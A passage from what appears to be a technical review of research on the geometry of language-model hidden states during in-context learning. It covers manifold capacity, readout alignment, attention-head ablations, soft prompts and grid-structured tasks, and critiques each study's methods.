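Shared directions can also lower capacity. Suppose every category's centre has the same component of length 10, plus an individual component of length 1. A category with a spread of 0.5 is small compared with its distance from the origin, but the classifier has to tell categories apart by their individual components, which are only twice as long as the spread. To help explain changes in capacity, Kirsanov and colleagues therefore measure how much the categories vary along the same axes, and how closely a category's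 axes align with its own centre.

Studies of language models calculate capacity in at least three ways. Xiong and colleagues compute an inverse capacity for each of two classes and average the two values. *Emergent Manifold Separability* applies the joint formula to a single division of the points into two classes. Kirsanov and colleagues randomly project the points into fewer and fewer dimensions and define capacity by the number of dimensions at which a hyperplane can no longer separate one category from the rest.

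The choice between the class-by-class calculation and the joint formula matters most when classes are correlated. With only two classes, subtracting the overall mean puts their centres on exactly opposite sides of the origin, although the original theory assumes that centres are independent. The joint formula accounts for this relation, which the class-by-class calculation ignores. Capacities from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even for the same model and layer, and it is safer to compare conditions within one study.

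### Learning a category from few examples

Capacity describes the best possible boundary, which a learner with few examples may not find. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022) analysed a simple learner that averages m labelled examples of each category and assigns a new point to the category with the nearer average. Their signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the mean margin by which a new point is nearer to the correct average, divided by the standard deviation of that margin.

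For two categories with equal spread, the version that Xiong and colleagues use reduces to

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\Delta^2}{2\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{Dm} + \Delta^2\left(A_0 + \dfrac{A_1}{m}\right) + \dfrac{S}{m}}}$$

Δ is the distance between the two centres divided by the typical spread within a category. D is the categories' average participation ratio. $A_0$ is the share of variance in the new point's own category that lies along the line between the centres, and $A_1$ is the same share for the other category. S measures the extent to which the two categories vary in the same directions.

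More examples reduce every source of noise except $A_0$, which comes from the new point itself. If a category varies strongly along the line between the centres, some of its members will fall near the other category no matter how many examples the learner averages.

Suppose Δ is 1, the learner has one example per category, and all the overlap terms are zero. The SNR is then $\sqrt{D}/2$. Raising D from 4 to 16 doubles the SNR from 1 to 2, and if the margin follows a normal distribution, the error rate falls from 16% to about 2%. The extra dimensions help because the new point and the stored example each deviate from the centre at random. In more dimensions, those deviations are closer to perpendicular, so they interfere less with the comparison.

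Dimension therefore has opposite effects on the two measures. Spreading the same variance over more directions lowers capacity, because the manifolds constrain the hyperplane in more directions, but it can help a learner that compares averages. A fall in dimension as a model receives more demonstrations helps linear separation, but may not make the categories easier to learn from one example.

### From images to language models

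Cohen, Chung and colleagues measured manifold capacity in image-recognition networks, and others measured it in recordings from the visual system and in speech-recognition networks. Chung and colleagues had already tested the theory on data from GoogLeNet, an image network. They modelled one class of images as an ellipsoid that varied in 1,023 directions, and found that its effective dimension was about 15 when the ellipsoid was small.

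Mamou, Le and colleagues (2020) were the first to apply the method to transformers, in *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations*. They studied BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, along with several related models and an early GPT. Their categories included 80 common words, 33 parts of speech and 61 types of meaning, with 50 instances of each.

When a word was masked in BERT's input, the manifold capacity of the hidden states at that position rose across the layers, for both words and parts of speech. The manifolds became smaller and lower-dimensional, and their centres became less correlated. When the word was visible, capacity fell across the layers. The input vector already identifies the word, so word categories are most separable at the start, before later layers mix in context.

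Capacity can therefore rise or fall across the layers of the same model, depending on the token. The last token of an in-context learning prompt is more like BERT's masked token, since the model has to predict something there that the token itself does not contain. We might expect the capacity for answer categories to rise there even without demonstrations, so a rise across layers is weak evidence of task inference, just as a peak in ID is.

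*Emergent Manifold Separability* tracked capacity over time, instead of across layers, as models reasoned step by step. In one experiment, Ministral 3 8B evaluated 256 nested true-or-false expressions. Capacity for an intermediate result peaked just before the model wrote it down, dropped quickly, then rose again, but less, when a later step needed that result. Capacity therefore changed while estimates of ID from TwoNN and the participation ratio both stayed around 10.

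After an intermediate result's capacity had dropped to near the random baseline, linear classifiers trained on the same hidden states could still recover the result with over 90% accuracy for the next two steps. The paper interprets this to mean that the model retains the information but no longer keeps it ready for use. A simpler possible explanation is that a trained classifier can search all the coordinates for one useful direction and still misclassify a few points, whereas capacity depends on how many random dimensions are needed to classify every point correctly. A weak but reliable signal in one direction could therefore be enough for accurate classification but not for high capacity.

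### What limits the estimates

Capacity depends on labels that the experimenter chooses. It can show that a layer separates "Joy" from "Anger", but not that it separates categories nobody tested. If prompts are grouped by their correct answers, capacity measures how easily a linear classifier could read out the answer. Grouping them by task would measure whether the hidden states distinguish the tasks, which is closer to measuring task inference.

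Capacity measures only linear separation. If one category occupies the middle of an axis and another occupies both ends, a rule based on distance from the middle separates them perfectly, but no single hyperplane can. This restriction is reasonable at the last layer, because the model's output step is linear, but harder to justify in the middle of the network, where the remaining layers can compute nonlinear functions. Mamou and colleagues found that capacity fell across BERT's layers when they grouped words by their depth in a sentence's grammatical tree. They suggest that a measure designed for categories may not suit a numerical quantity like depth.

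The theory becomes exact only as the numbers of manifolds and dimensions both go to infinity. Mamou and colleagues used at least 22 categories in each dataset whose size they list, and their theoretical capacities matched simulations. Studies of in-context learning use far fewer categories. Kirsanov and colleagues use four or five per task, and Xiong and colleagues use two. With so few, the manifolds go from separable to inseparable gradually, and Kirsanov and colleagues take the midpoint as the critical dimension. Their capacities are still useful for comparing conditions, but we shouldn't take them as predictions of how many categories the model could hold.

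Estimates also depend on the number of points per category. Suppose each category consists of M points scattered at random, with nothing in common except their label. Separating P categories then means separating PM random points, which takes PM/2 dimensions, so the capacity is

$$\alpha = \frac{2}{M}$$

Mamou and colleagues use this as a lower bound and find that most networks with random weights stay close to it. The bound is 0.04 for their 50 instances per category and 0.02 for the 100 sentences per category in Kirsanov and colleagues' main dataset. It is about 0.03 for Kirsanov and colleagues' other two datasets, which have 63 and 65 points per category. A capacity of 0.03 would therefore be above the level expected from random points in the main dataset but not in the other two.

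Adding a point to a category cannot raise its capacity, because the hyperplane must then classify one more point correctly. Capacity estimates from two experimental conditions are therefore comparable only if they use the same number of points per category. Even then, a single mislabelled or unusual sentence can become an anchor point and lower the estimate, since the theory allows no classification errors.

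Whether a hyperplane can separate the categories in the full space is usually uninformative. Kirsanov and colleagues' 500 test sentences lie in a 4,096-dimensional space, where a hyperplane can produce any labelling of 500 points in general position, even a meaningless one. Capacity is instead based on how many random dimensions are needed to separate the categories. Separating 500 randomly scattered points takes about 250 dimensions, so any smaller number means that the categories have some structure.

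The right baseline for hidden states may differ from 2/M because they are not randomly scattered. Researchers could estimate it by shuffling the category labels among the measured points and recomputing the capacity at every layer and number of demonstrations. If demonstrations raise the capacity as much for the shuffled labels as for the real ones, they have changed the overall shape of the cloud of points without making the real categories more distinct.

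## Category separation under demonstrations, instructions and trained prompts

Kirsanov and colleagues used manifold capacity to compare three ways of getting a model to classify: demonstrations, a written instruction, and a short sequence of vectors trained for the task. All three can give good accuracy, but they change the hidden states at different layers and tokens. Some prompts with almost the same capacity differed widely in accuracy, so a model can separate the categories well and still give the wrong answers.

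### One set of sentences, three tasks

The researchers prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the sentences for the main dataset, conveying the emotion and topic without naming them so that a classifier couldn't simply match words. One sentence, "Tomorrow's blood test results might reveal something I'm not prepared to handle", is labeled Fear for sentiment, Health for topic and Literal for intent. The dataset has 500 test sentences, 100 in each category, and another 500 to draw demonstrations from.

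Most of the experiments use Llama-3.1-8B to classify sentiment. The instruction prompt names the task and lists the five categories. The demonstration prompts contain 1 to 40 labelled sentences and no explanation. A control prompt is just the test sentence followed by "Category:". Kirsanov and colleagues repeated the experiments with Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model with 26 layers. They also repeated the sentiment experiments on two datasets not written by a language model: AG News, which has four categories, and TREC, which sorts questions by the kind of answer they ask for. They dropped TREC's sixth category, abbreviations, because it had too few questions.

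On sentiment, the instruction gave higher accuracy than five or fewer demonstrations. Larger sets did better than the instruction, but accuracy soon levelled off as the number of demonstrations grew.

The demonstrations used one of three kinds of label: the correct words, arbitrary letters, or the correct words consistently swapped, so that joyful sentences might always be labeled "Anger". The model needed more demonstrations when the labels were letters. With swapped words, accuracy was low whether the researchers scored the answers against the swapped labels or the original ones.

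### The sentence and the last token

Demonstrations raised the average capacity over the test sentence's tokens in the early and middle layers, with a peak around layer 12 of 32. The instruction had little effect there, even though it also came before the sentence. The kind of label made almost no difference. Kirsanov and colleagues conclude that the example sentences shape this part of the processing more than the mapping from sentences to labels does.

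However, all three kinds of label group the sentences the same way. Calling the joyful sentences "Anger" or "B" still marks them as belonging together, so a model that learned the groups from the labels could separate the sentiments equally well with all three. Random labels, like those Pan and colleagues used, would have broken up the groups.

In a more informative experiment from the same study, Kirsanov and colleagues labelled the demonstrations by one property, such as topic, and measured capacity for another, such as sentiment, so the labels gave no information about the categories being measured. Capacity still rose in the middle layers, with a similar profile, but less than when the labels matched. The example sentences therefore seem to account for part of the increase, and relevant labels add to it.

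The instruction raised capacity at the last token above the control from about layer 8 to the output, and demonstrations raised it further. Even about two demonstrations separated the categories better than the instruction did, although they produced less accurate answers.

The choice of labels mattered more at this position. Letters gave much lower capacity than category words, while swapped words gave about the same capacity as correct ones. This may be because words like "Joy" and "Anger" indicate that the task is about emotion even when attached to the wrong sentences, and letters don't.

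Adding more demonstrations of a different task raised last-token capacity for the unrelated categories in the early layers and lowered it in the late layers. When the labels matched the categories, capacity rose from around layer 12 through to the final layer. The example sentences alone can't explain this difference, because all three tasks use the same pool.

This is good evidence that the late-layer geometry depends on the task, but the geometry may partly reflect the answer the model is about to give. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, capacity rose just before the model wrote down an intermediate result, starting in the middle layers and peaking in the deep ones. A model classifying sentiment also has to select its answer word at the last token, which could separate the sentiments there.

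In this experiment, the dimension of the categories fell as demonstrations were added, whether the demonstrations were relevant or irrelevant, so a fall in dimension did not indicate which task the model was performing. Late-layer capacity rose in one case and fell in the other. This difference followed how closely each category's directions of variation aligned with its centre.

The radius in this study is the greatest distance between two points in a category, so two unusual sentences out of 100 can keep it large even if the other 98 move closer together. Neither this radius nor the participation ratio is computed from anchor points, so the finding that lower dimension accounts for much of the increase in capacity is based only on a comparison of trends.

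### High capacity with low accuracy

With five demonstrations, one for each sentiment, accuracy ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.6 depending on which examples the prompt contained, but capacity at the final layer hardly changed. Even the least accurate runs had clearly higher capacity than the instruction prompt, and the five worst runs had almost the same capacity at every layer as the five best. Kirsanov and colleagues conclude that the failures come mainly from poor readout alignment, meaning that the model's output layer makes poor use of the separation in its hidden states.

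A model can mislabel inputs even when its hidden states separate the categories perfectly. Suppose hidden states have two coordinates. The first is 1 for every positive review and −1 for every negative one, and the second is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model chooses a label by the sign of the dot product between the hidden state and the difference between the two labels' output vectors. Accuracy is 100% if this difference points along the first coordinate, about 72% if it is at 60 degrees to that coordinate, and 50% if it is at a right angle.

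The model computes its answer from the final hidden state alone, using the same output matrix for every prompt. So if two sets of demonstrations give accuracies of 10% and 60% on the same test sentences, they must produce different final hidden states. Capacity can still be the same for both, because rotating a whole point cloud doesn't change its capacity. Readout alignment depends on where the hidden states lie relative to the label vectors, so poor alignment is also a property of the hidden states.

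The accuracies may also be low because, in the worst runs, the model often answered with words that were not labels. Kirsanov and colleagues let the model choose from its whole vocabulary and counted any word other than the correct label as wrong. Always giving the same sentiment would score 0.2 on this balanced test, but the worst runs scored below 0.1. The model would then have failed to infer the set of allowed answers, which is part of the task, despite separating the sentiments well. Reporting the share of answers that were valid labels in each run would show how often this happened.

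Capacity may also be too insensitive to distinguish good runs from bad ones. It changed with letter labels and with the instruction, so it was not at its maximum in every condition. But capacity allows no classification errors, so a few ambiguous test sentences could limit it to a similar value in every run, even if the other sentences were better separated in some runs.

Kirsanov and colleagues propose, as future work, training a separate classifier on the final hidden states of each run and comparing its accuracy with the model's own. This would test the readout explanation more directly. If the classifier did equally well on the best and worst runs, the explanation would gain support. If it also failed on the worst runs, the categories would be less accessible than their capacity suggests.

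### Replacing the model's output layer with a classifier

*Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* (2024) had already made a similar comparison on six models and ten datasets. For each category, the researchers averaged the final hidden states of 16 labelled prompts to get a centroid, then gave each test prompt the label of the nearest centroid. This scored about 20% higher than the strongest existing method for correcting the model's output, and in some cases around twice as high as ordinary in-context learning. The researchers restricted the model's own answers to the label words, so invalid answers can't explain the gap.

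The researchers also tested Llama-2-7B with four film-review demonstrations in every possible order. The centroid classifier's accuracy stayed high and varied little compared with the other methods. This supports the readout explanation, at least for sensitivity to the order of demonstrations.

They also measured how far two categories overlap when projected onto a single direction. If each category's density has an area of 1 and the two overlap in an area of 0.4, any classifier using only that direction has an error rate of at least 20% on equally common categories. With OPT-2.7B, overlap under the model's own output layer stayed high as K increased, while overlap under the centroid classifier fell considerably. Demonstrations made the categories easier to separate, but mostly in directions that the output layer did not use. GPT2-XL's hidden states, however, did not separate better with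 more demonstrations.

The centroid classifier has an advantage because it receives extra labelled examples. To control for this, the researchers gave the same examples to a centroid classifier that used the model's output probabilities over the whole vocabulary, and this second classifier did worse. The extra labels alone therefore don't explain the result. But as *What do your logits know?* (2026) emphasises, a successful classifier shows only that the hidden states contain the information, not that the model uses it.

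The best direction for separating the categories also depends on the dataset. With OPT-2.7B, centroids from the same dataset improved on ordinary in-context learning by 12 to 39 points. Centroids from restaurant reviews still improved scores on laptop reviews by 21 to 29 points, and vice versa. Between the other pairs of datasets with the same three labels, the score changed by only −4 to +10 points. A fixed output matrix can't match all of these directions, so the model has to move the hidden states to fit it.

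In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) had language models read a random walk across a grid with a fruit name at each point, then name the fruit two steps to the right of a given one. Each demonstration used a new arrangement of fruit. As the number of demonstrations increased from 0 to 32, three Qwen3 models became more accurate, but linear classifiers recovered the grid from their hidden states about equally well throughout.

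Demonstrations changed the location of that information. The hidden states shifted in a direction nearly perpendicular to the directions that encoded the grid. The encoding directions also changed, overlapping less with the original ones, and a classifier trained on states from prompts with demonstrations failed on states from prompts without them. Relative to removing random directions, removing the grid information hurt accuracy more when the prompt included demonstrations, which suggests that the model relied more on the grid in that case. A measure that ignores shifts and rotations would not detect the change in location.

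Pretraining provides a cleaner example of information that a model encodes but does not use in its output. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) took a hidden state for the phrase "The keys to the cabinet" from an early checkpoint of Pythia-1B. The output matrix from that checkpoint gave "is" a higher score than "are". The matrix from the end of training, applied to the same hidden state, scored "are" higher. Only the matrix differed, so the change was due to the readout. During in-context learning, demonstrations can't change the matrix, so any improvement in its alignment with the hidden states has to come from the hidden states.

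### Separability and alignment across layers

In *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) measured separability and alignment at every layer of seven Llama and Gemma models on six datasets, usually with K = 8. Three of these researchers also carried out the study of recognition and learning heads.

For two labels A and B, let S(u) be the share of hidden states that fall on the correct side of a boundary perpendicular to direction u. The model's accuracy can't exceed the best value over all directions:

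$$\text{accuracy} \leq S^* = \max_u S(u)$$

The model reaches this limit if no other word scores higher than both labels and if the difference between the labels' output vectors, $E_A - E_B$, points in the best direction. Yang and colleagues call these conditions output alignment and directional alignment. They estimate S* by training a logistic classifier on half of the hidden states and testing it on the other half. To measure output alignment at an earlier layer, they apply the model's output matrix directly to that layer's hidden states, skipping the remaining layers.

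With demonstrations, separability rose in the early layers and then levelled off. Alignment stayed low during this stage and rose sharply afterwards. Without demonstrations, the classifier separated the labels almost as well, but alignment rose much less. Increasing K from 4 to 24 had little effect on separability but steadily improved alignment. Choosing demonstrations similar to the query raised accuracy and alignment.

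For Llama-3-8B, accuracy averaged over the datasets rose from 0.30% without demonstrations to 76.20% with eight. The tasks have between two and six labels, so 0.30% means that the model almost never produced a valid label. Most of the prompts didn't indicate which words to use, so much of the improvement may come from learning the allowed answers. Not all of it can, because directional alignment, which compares only the label vectors with each other, also improved.

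Yang and colleagues' "effective dimension" is the participation ratio of all the hidden states together, or of the hidden states for each pair of labels when there are more than two labels. It rose and then fell across the layers when the prompt contained demonstrations, but kept rising without them. Doimo and colleagues, by contrast, found a peak in intrinsic dimension in Llama-3-8B even without demonstrations (K = 0). The fall in effective dimension began as alignment improved, which suggests that the hidden states were concentrating along the label directions. It may therefore mark where the model starts to form an answer.

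The pattern in effective dimension also appeared when symbols such as "@" and "#" replaced the label words, although alignment improved less. Yang and colleagues examined which words corresponded to the main directions of variation in the 80-layer Llama-2-70B. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the ordinary label "False" appeared at layer 24. The symbols appeared only at layer 45 and competed with the ordinary labels until the end. A similar conflict between each word's usual meaning and its new use could explain why Kirsanov and colleagues' model did poorly with swapped labels.

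### The attention heads behind each stage

Yang and colleagues linked the stages to two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads attend to the token immediately before the current one. Induction heads look for earlier places where the current token appeared and attend to what followed. At the colon after the final "Sentiment", for instance, an induction head attends to the labels that followed earlier colons and copies information from them. The researchers switched off the 10% of heads that most strongly showed each pattern:

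| Heads switched off in Llama-2-70B | Accuracy | Main effect on hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.57% | None |
| Random heads | 79.13% | Negligible |
| Previous-token heads | 33.11% | Lower separability |
| Induction heads | 2.50% | Lower alignment |

Switching off the induction heads left separability largely intact, but accuracy was only 2.50%. This is far below the accuracy of guessing among the labels, so the model was probably no longer identifying which answers were allowed. Adding these heads' average output to prompts without demonstrations improved accuracy, which suggests that the output can act as a task vector.

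Without demonstrations, switching off the previous-token heads still reduced separability, while switching off the induction heads had almost no effect. This is further evidence that separability in the early layers comes from ordinary processing of the query and needn't indicate task inference.

The importance of each kind of head also depends on whether the right answer appears in the prompt. In one experiment, the model had to give a famous person's profession after four demonstrations, none of which had the same profession as the query. Switching off the previous-token heads reduced accuracy more than switching off the induction heads. This makes sense if induction heads mainly copy labels, because the prompt did not contain the correct label.

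Kirsanov et al. and Yang et al. both find that prompts can differ greatly in accuracy but only slightly in how well they separate the categories. They disagree about how much demonstrations improve separation. Kirsanov et al. found a clear rise in last-token capacity, whereas Yang et al. found little change in classifier accuracy. Their different measures could explain this. For example, if two round, normally distributed clouds have centres four standard deviations apart, the best boundary already classifies 97.7% of the points correctly. Halving the spread can add only 2.3 percentage points to accuracy, but could raise capacity considerably. The datasets also differ, so applying both measures to the same hidden states would be a better test.

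### Trained prompts

Kirsanov and colleagues also trained soft prompts, which are sequences of vectors placed before the input. Training adjusts these vectors to make the correct label more probable and leaves the model's weights unchanged. They started each prompt as one or more copies of the vector for "Category" and trained it for 30 passes over the training sentences. They tried lengths from 1 to 20 vectors and found that length did not significantly affect accuracy.

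Soft prompts were more accurate than demonstrations, but they were trained on 500 labelled sentences, while a demonstration prompt contained at most 40.

Trained prompts affected the hidden states mainly in the later layers. Averaged over the sentence, capacity did not show the peak around layer 12 that demonstrations produced. At the last token, capacity rose later than with either demonstrations or an instruction, and ended between the two. Capacity for the other tasks fell more than it did with demonstrations. With topic prompts, for example, the model kept less of the separation between sentiments.

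The most accurate prompts therefore did not have the highest capacity. Kirsanov and colleagues attribute these prompts' accuracy mainly to better readout alignment. This is plausible because training directly rewards the correct output word, so the prompt vectors can improve accuracy by moving hidden states towards the right label without separating the categories further. Kirsanov and colleagues did not measure alignment directly, but this explanation could be tested with Yang and colleagues' measures.

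The missing peak also fits the idea that example sentences cause the change in the middle layers, since a soft prompt contains no example sentences. A model can evidently perform the task well without that change. The change might still help when the model has to infer the task from demonstrations, which a soft prompt does not require.

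## Experiments with tasks built to known structure

When demonstrations label joyful sentences "Joy", a model can answer from what it learned about joy in pretraining. Its hidden states may then separate the sentences more cleanly because the prompt cued a familiar category, even if the model inferred no rule from the examples. Meaningless labels remove the hint in the word, but the sentences still fall into groups the model learned in pretraining. Researchers can reduce this problem by building tasks around a rule or arrangement that pretraining is unlikely to have supplied. Because they choose the structure, they know in advance what to look for in the hidden states.

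### Labels taken from the model's own hidden states

Xiong and colleagues derived their labels from the model itself. They ran each sentence through the model and averaged the hidden states over its tokens at one layer, which gives a vector h for the sentence. They then chose a direction w and labelled the sentence by the side on which it falls:

$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w \cdot h > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

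Seven of the directions were the 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th, 32nd, 128th and 512th principal components, ranked by how much the sentences vary along them. An eighth came from a linear classifier trained on the dataset's own labels, such as whether an action is morally acceptable. This direction follows a familiar category, so it serves as an easy case.

The prompt describes the task as a neurofeedback experiment, in which the model has to learn how a score reflects its own "neural activation". Each prompt contains 500 demonstrations, each a sentence followed by a score of 0 or 1. The researchers read the model's guess for each sentence just before its true score appears, so a single prompt shows how accuracy changes as examples accumulate. For each combination of direction and layer, they ran 100 sequences and then repeated them with every 0 and 1 swapped, making 200 trials. They swapped the scores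 so that a general preference for one digit would not be mistaken for learning.

The experiments covered eight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, on a dataset of everyday moral judgements. Labels came from five layers spread over each model's depth. Qwen3-4B was also tested on four other datasets, including film reviews and fake news.

Accuracy rose with the number of examples, faster and further for the easy directions (the classifier's direction and the 1st, 2nd, 4th and 8th components) than for the hard ones (the 32nd, 128th and 512th components). In the final layer, manifold capacity and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) rose with more examples for the easy directions, while the effective radius and dimension of the two classes fell. For the hard directions, capacity stayed low, SNR stayed near zero, and radius and dimension hardly changed or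 rose slightly.

Across all these conditions, the four measures correlated with accuracy as follows:

| Measure | Eight models, one dataset | Qwen3-4B, five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Dimension | −0.87 | −0.58 |
| Radius | −0.78 | −0.55 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.71 | 0.34 |

Dimension alone would explain about 76% of the variance in accuracy in the first column but only 34% in the second, and SNR alone would explain 50% and 12%. The relation between geometry and accuracy therefore depends considerably on the data, even within one model.

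### A rule based on class averages

Xiong and colleagues also compared the models' guesses with those of six simple learning rules that used the same final-layer states. A prototype rule, the same kind of nearest-average learner that the SNR applies to, matched best. The alternatives included comparing a sentence with every stored example, copying the label of the single nearest one, and adjusting a linear boundary after each example. Even the best match was far from perfect, since none of the rules is plotted much above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is roughly chance.

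Some of the linear rules classified the sentences more accurately than the language models did. The hidden states therefore contained information about the labels that the models did not fully use.

A prototype rule would also have trouble with low-variance directions. If the sentences are normally distributed along a component that holds a share p of the total variance, splitting them at zero separates the two class averages by a squared distance of about 2.5p, relative to the spread within a class. This is 0.025 for a component with 1% of the variance and 0.00025 for one with 0.01%. If the sentences have a participation ratio of 50 and the learner averages 250 examples per class, the SNR formula for such learners predicts an accuracy of about 79% on the first component and 50%, or chance, on the second.

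The models' failure on the 512th component may therefore come from a signal too weak for averaging to detect. Xiong and colleagues interpret the results more broadly, as evidence that pretrained geometry limits which tasks a model can learn in context. The two explanations are compatible, but the calculation shows that a very simple learner would have the same limit.

The components may also have meanings that the model already learned in pretraining. Most align only modestly with the direction for moral judgement, so that category is an unlikely shortcut. But the first component could still separate, for example, personal anecdotes from general statements.

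### What the correlations leave open

Each data point in the correlations is one combination of model, direction, layer and number of examples. Capacity and accuracy both rise with prompt length on the easy directions, and both stay low on the hard ones, so the two would correlate strongly even if neither affected the other. For example, if accuracy goes from 55% to 65% to 75% while capacity goes from 0.02 to 0.03 to 0.04, the correlation is 1, but the growing number of examples could be raising each separately. A more informative test would be to fix the direction, the layer and the number of examples, and check whether the models with higher capacity are also more accurate.

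The swapped trials could be a strong control, depending on how the researchers grouped the states, which their definition of the classes leaves unclear. If they grouped the states from all 200 trials by the score shown in the prompt, every sentence would appear once in each class, so any separation between the classes would have to come from the scores rather than the content of the sentences. If they grouped the states by the original labels, the classes would be better separated along high-variance directions even before the model saw any examples.

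It is also unclear whether the averaged hidden states include the label. According to the appendix, the average covers the model's whole turn, apart from the header and the end-of-sequence token, and each turn in the prompt ends with the score. Xiong and colleagues do not mention leaving the score out. (When they first computed the labels, there was no score to include, so the question only affects the later measurements.)

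Including the score's own token would help separate the classes in every condition, but this effect is probably small because SNR stayed near zero on the hard directions. The token just before the score is a bigger concern, because the model computes its guess from that token's final-layer state. If the average includes this state, the classes will separate more when the guesses are correct, so geometry and accuracy would be partly correlated by construction. The inputs to the linear rules might also have contained the answers the rules were supposed to predict. Recomputing the averages from the sentence's words alone would remove both problems.

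Xiong and colleagues measured geometry only at the final layer, so their results don't show where in the network task inference happens. They also didn't change the geometry to test whether accuracy would change with it. Their experiment is good evidence that classes are better separated near the output when learning succeeds, but it doesn't show whether the separation produces the right answers or results from them.

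### Familiar words on an unfamiliar grid

Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR* 2025) built the structure into the order of the words instead of the labels. They placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid, then generated a sequence by walking from each word to a random neighbour. Llama-3.1-8B had to predict the next word in the sequence. Nothing in pretraining would indicate that "apple" is next to "bird" on the grid.

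The researchers averaged the hidden states of each word's occurrences among the last 50 tokens, which gives a point cloud with one point per word rather than one per prompt. They then plotted the cloud along its first two principal components. At layer 26, the points gradually formed a recognisable grid as the sequence grew from 200 to 1,400 tokens.

A ring of ten fruits and vegetables gave a similar result. In layer 6, "apple" and "orange" were close together, as their meanings would suggest. By layer 26, they were on opposite sides of the ring, where the researchers had placed them.

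To measure the match without relying on pictures, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy,

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

where $h_i$ is the average state for word i, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbouring words have similar hidden states. It would also be zero if all the words had the same state, but the plots show distinct points, and the results were similar, though noisier, after the researchers standardised the states to prevent such a collapse.

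The energy fell as the sequence grew, reaching its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise steeply. Park and colleagues conclude that the model learns the structure before it can make valid predictions. They suggest that it internally does something like energy minimisation, and they prove that the first two principal components of minimal-energy representations would produce this kind of picture.

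However, a much simpler process could produce the same picture. Suppose the words start with perpendicular vectors of equal length, and the model adds to each one half the average of its neighbours' vectors. On a ring of ten words, the two components that trace out the ring would have a variance of 1.97 each, compared with 1.33 for each of the next two and 0.25 for the last. A plot of the first two components would therefore show a ring. Attention heads that copy information from the previous token could do this mixing without representing the ring as a whole.

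Mixing in only the previous word would not explain why the grid takes so long to appear, since the averages always come from the last 50 tokens. The model must also be using information from further back. Park and colleagues considered whether it might simply look up a word's earlier occurrences and copy what followed. If the current word is equally likely to be any of n words, the chance that it has already appeared in a context of length l is

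$$1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l}$$

For 50 words, this is 64% after 50 tokens and 87% after 100. The model's accuracy instead rose slowly at first and then quickly. It also did not fit the curve for a model that needs to see each word twice. Perfect copying after one or two occurrences is therefore unlikely, but a less reliable copying process that needs many occurrences could still produce a slow start.

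The transition to the fast phase came later on larger grids, and its position followed a power law in the number of words. Park and colleagues compare this with percolation, in which adding links at random to a network eventually joins most of it into one piece. They call the analogy loose, because their grids are too small to test it properly.

Another experiment arranged the days of the week on a ring in the wrong order. The first two principal components at layer 21 still showed the ordinary weekly cycle, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model nevertheless performed well on the new order. A plot of only the first two components would have missed the structure needed for this task, which lay in directions with less variance than the weekly cycle from pretraining.

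Adding a second ring could also raise the dimension. If the weekly cycle has a variance of 1 along each of its two axes, its participation ratio is 2. Adding the second ring, with a variance of 0.3 along each of two further axes, raises the ratio to about 3.1. In Xiong and colleagues' experiment, the dimension of each class fell when learning succeeded. Inferring a structure from context could therefore plausibly raise or lower dimension, depending on whether the model adds new distinctions or reduces variation within existing groups.

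In a preliminary intervention, Park and colleagues also changed the words' positions along the principal components. This affected how well the model predicted valid neighbours, which suggests that the components contribute to its answers.

### Straighter paths in some tasks

Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, used a larger grid of 36 words with Gemma-2-27B. They treated the hidden states of successive tokens as a path and measured how sharply it turns. If $v_k$ is the step from token k to the next one, the angle at each turn is

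$$c_k = \arccos\left(\frac{v_{k+1} \cdot v_k}{\lVert v_{k+1}\rVert\,\lVert v_k\rVert}\right)$$

They averaged these angles over a sequence and defined "straightening" as the drop in this average since the first layer. The idea is that a straight path makes the next state easier to predict, because the model only has to continue in the same direction.

In ordinary narrative text, straightening was greatest in layers 15 to 25, and shuffling the tokens reduced it. On the grid, the path through short walks that had not appeared before became straighter as the context grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens, and the model increasingly favoured valid neighbours over other words. Including a test walk once near the start of the context barely changed the model's predictions or the straightening, so the model was not relying on copying that walk.

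Straightening correlated at 0.99 with the model's scores for valid neighbours. But this correlation is based on averages at only five context lengths, and both quantities rose with context length, so it has the same weakness as the correlations in Xiong and colleagues' study.

The participation ratio of the path fell by about 1.4 standard deviations between short and long contexts. This ratio describes seven consecutive tokens within one prompt, so it can't be higher than 6. It measures roughly how many directions the model's states move in as it reads, which isn't directly related to the dimension of a cloud of states from different prompts.

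A harder version of the task tested whether the model could generalise beyond the word pairs it had seen. Each position on a hidden four-by-four grid had four words, and each step of the walk showed one of the current position's words at random. The researchers left some word pairs out of the context, although other words from the same two positions appeared together. The model still favoured the missing pairs over invalid ones, though less strongly than pairs it had seen, and its path still became straighter.

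Copying observed pairs can't explain this. But the four words at each position had similar meanings, such as four animals or four foods, so after seeing several animals followed by foods, a model could use its existing knowledge of these categories to predict a new pair. Repeating the test with unrelated words at each position would show whether the model can infer the groups from context alone.

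Few-shot tasks gave a different pattern. Hosseini and colleagues split each example into its question, the formatting between question and answer, and the answer itself. When the model had to name a country's capital, the path through the formatting became steadily straighter with more examples. The path through the question became less straight after the first example, and the path through the answer did not change significantly. With riddles, the path through the answer became less straight.

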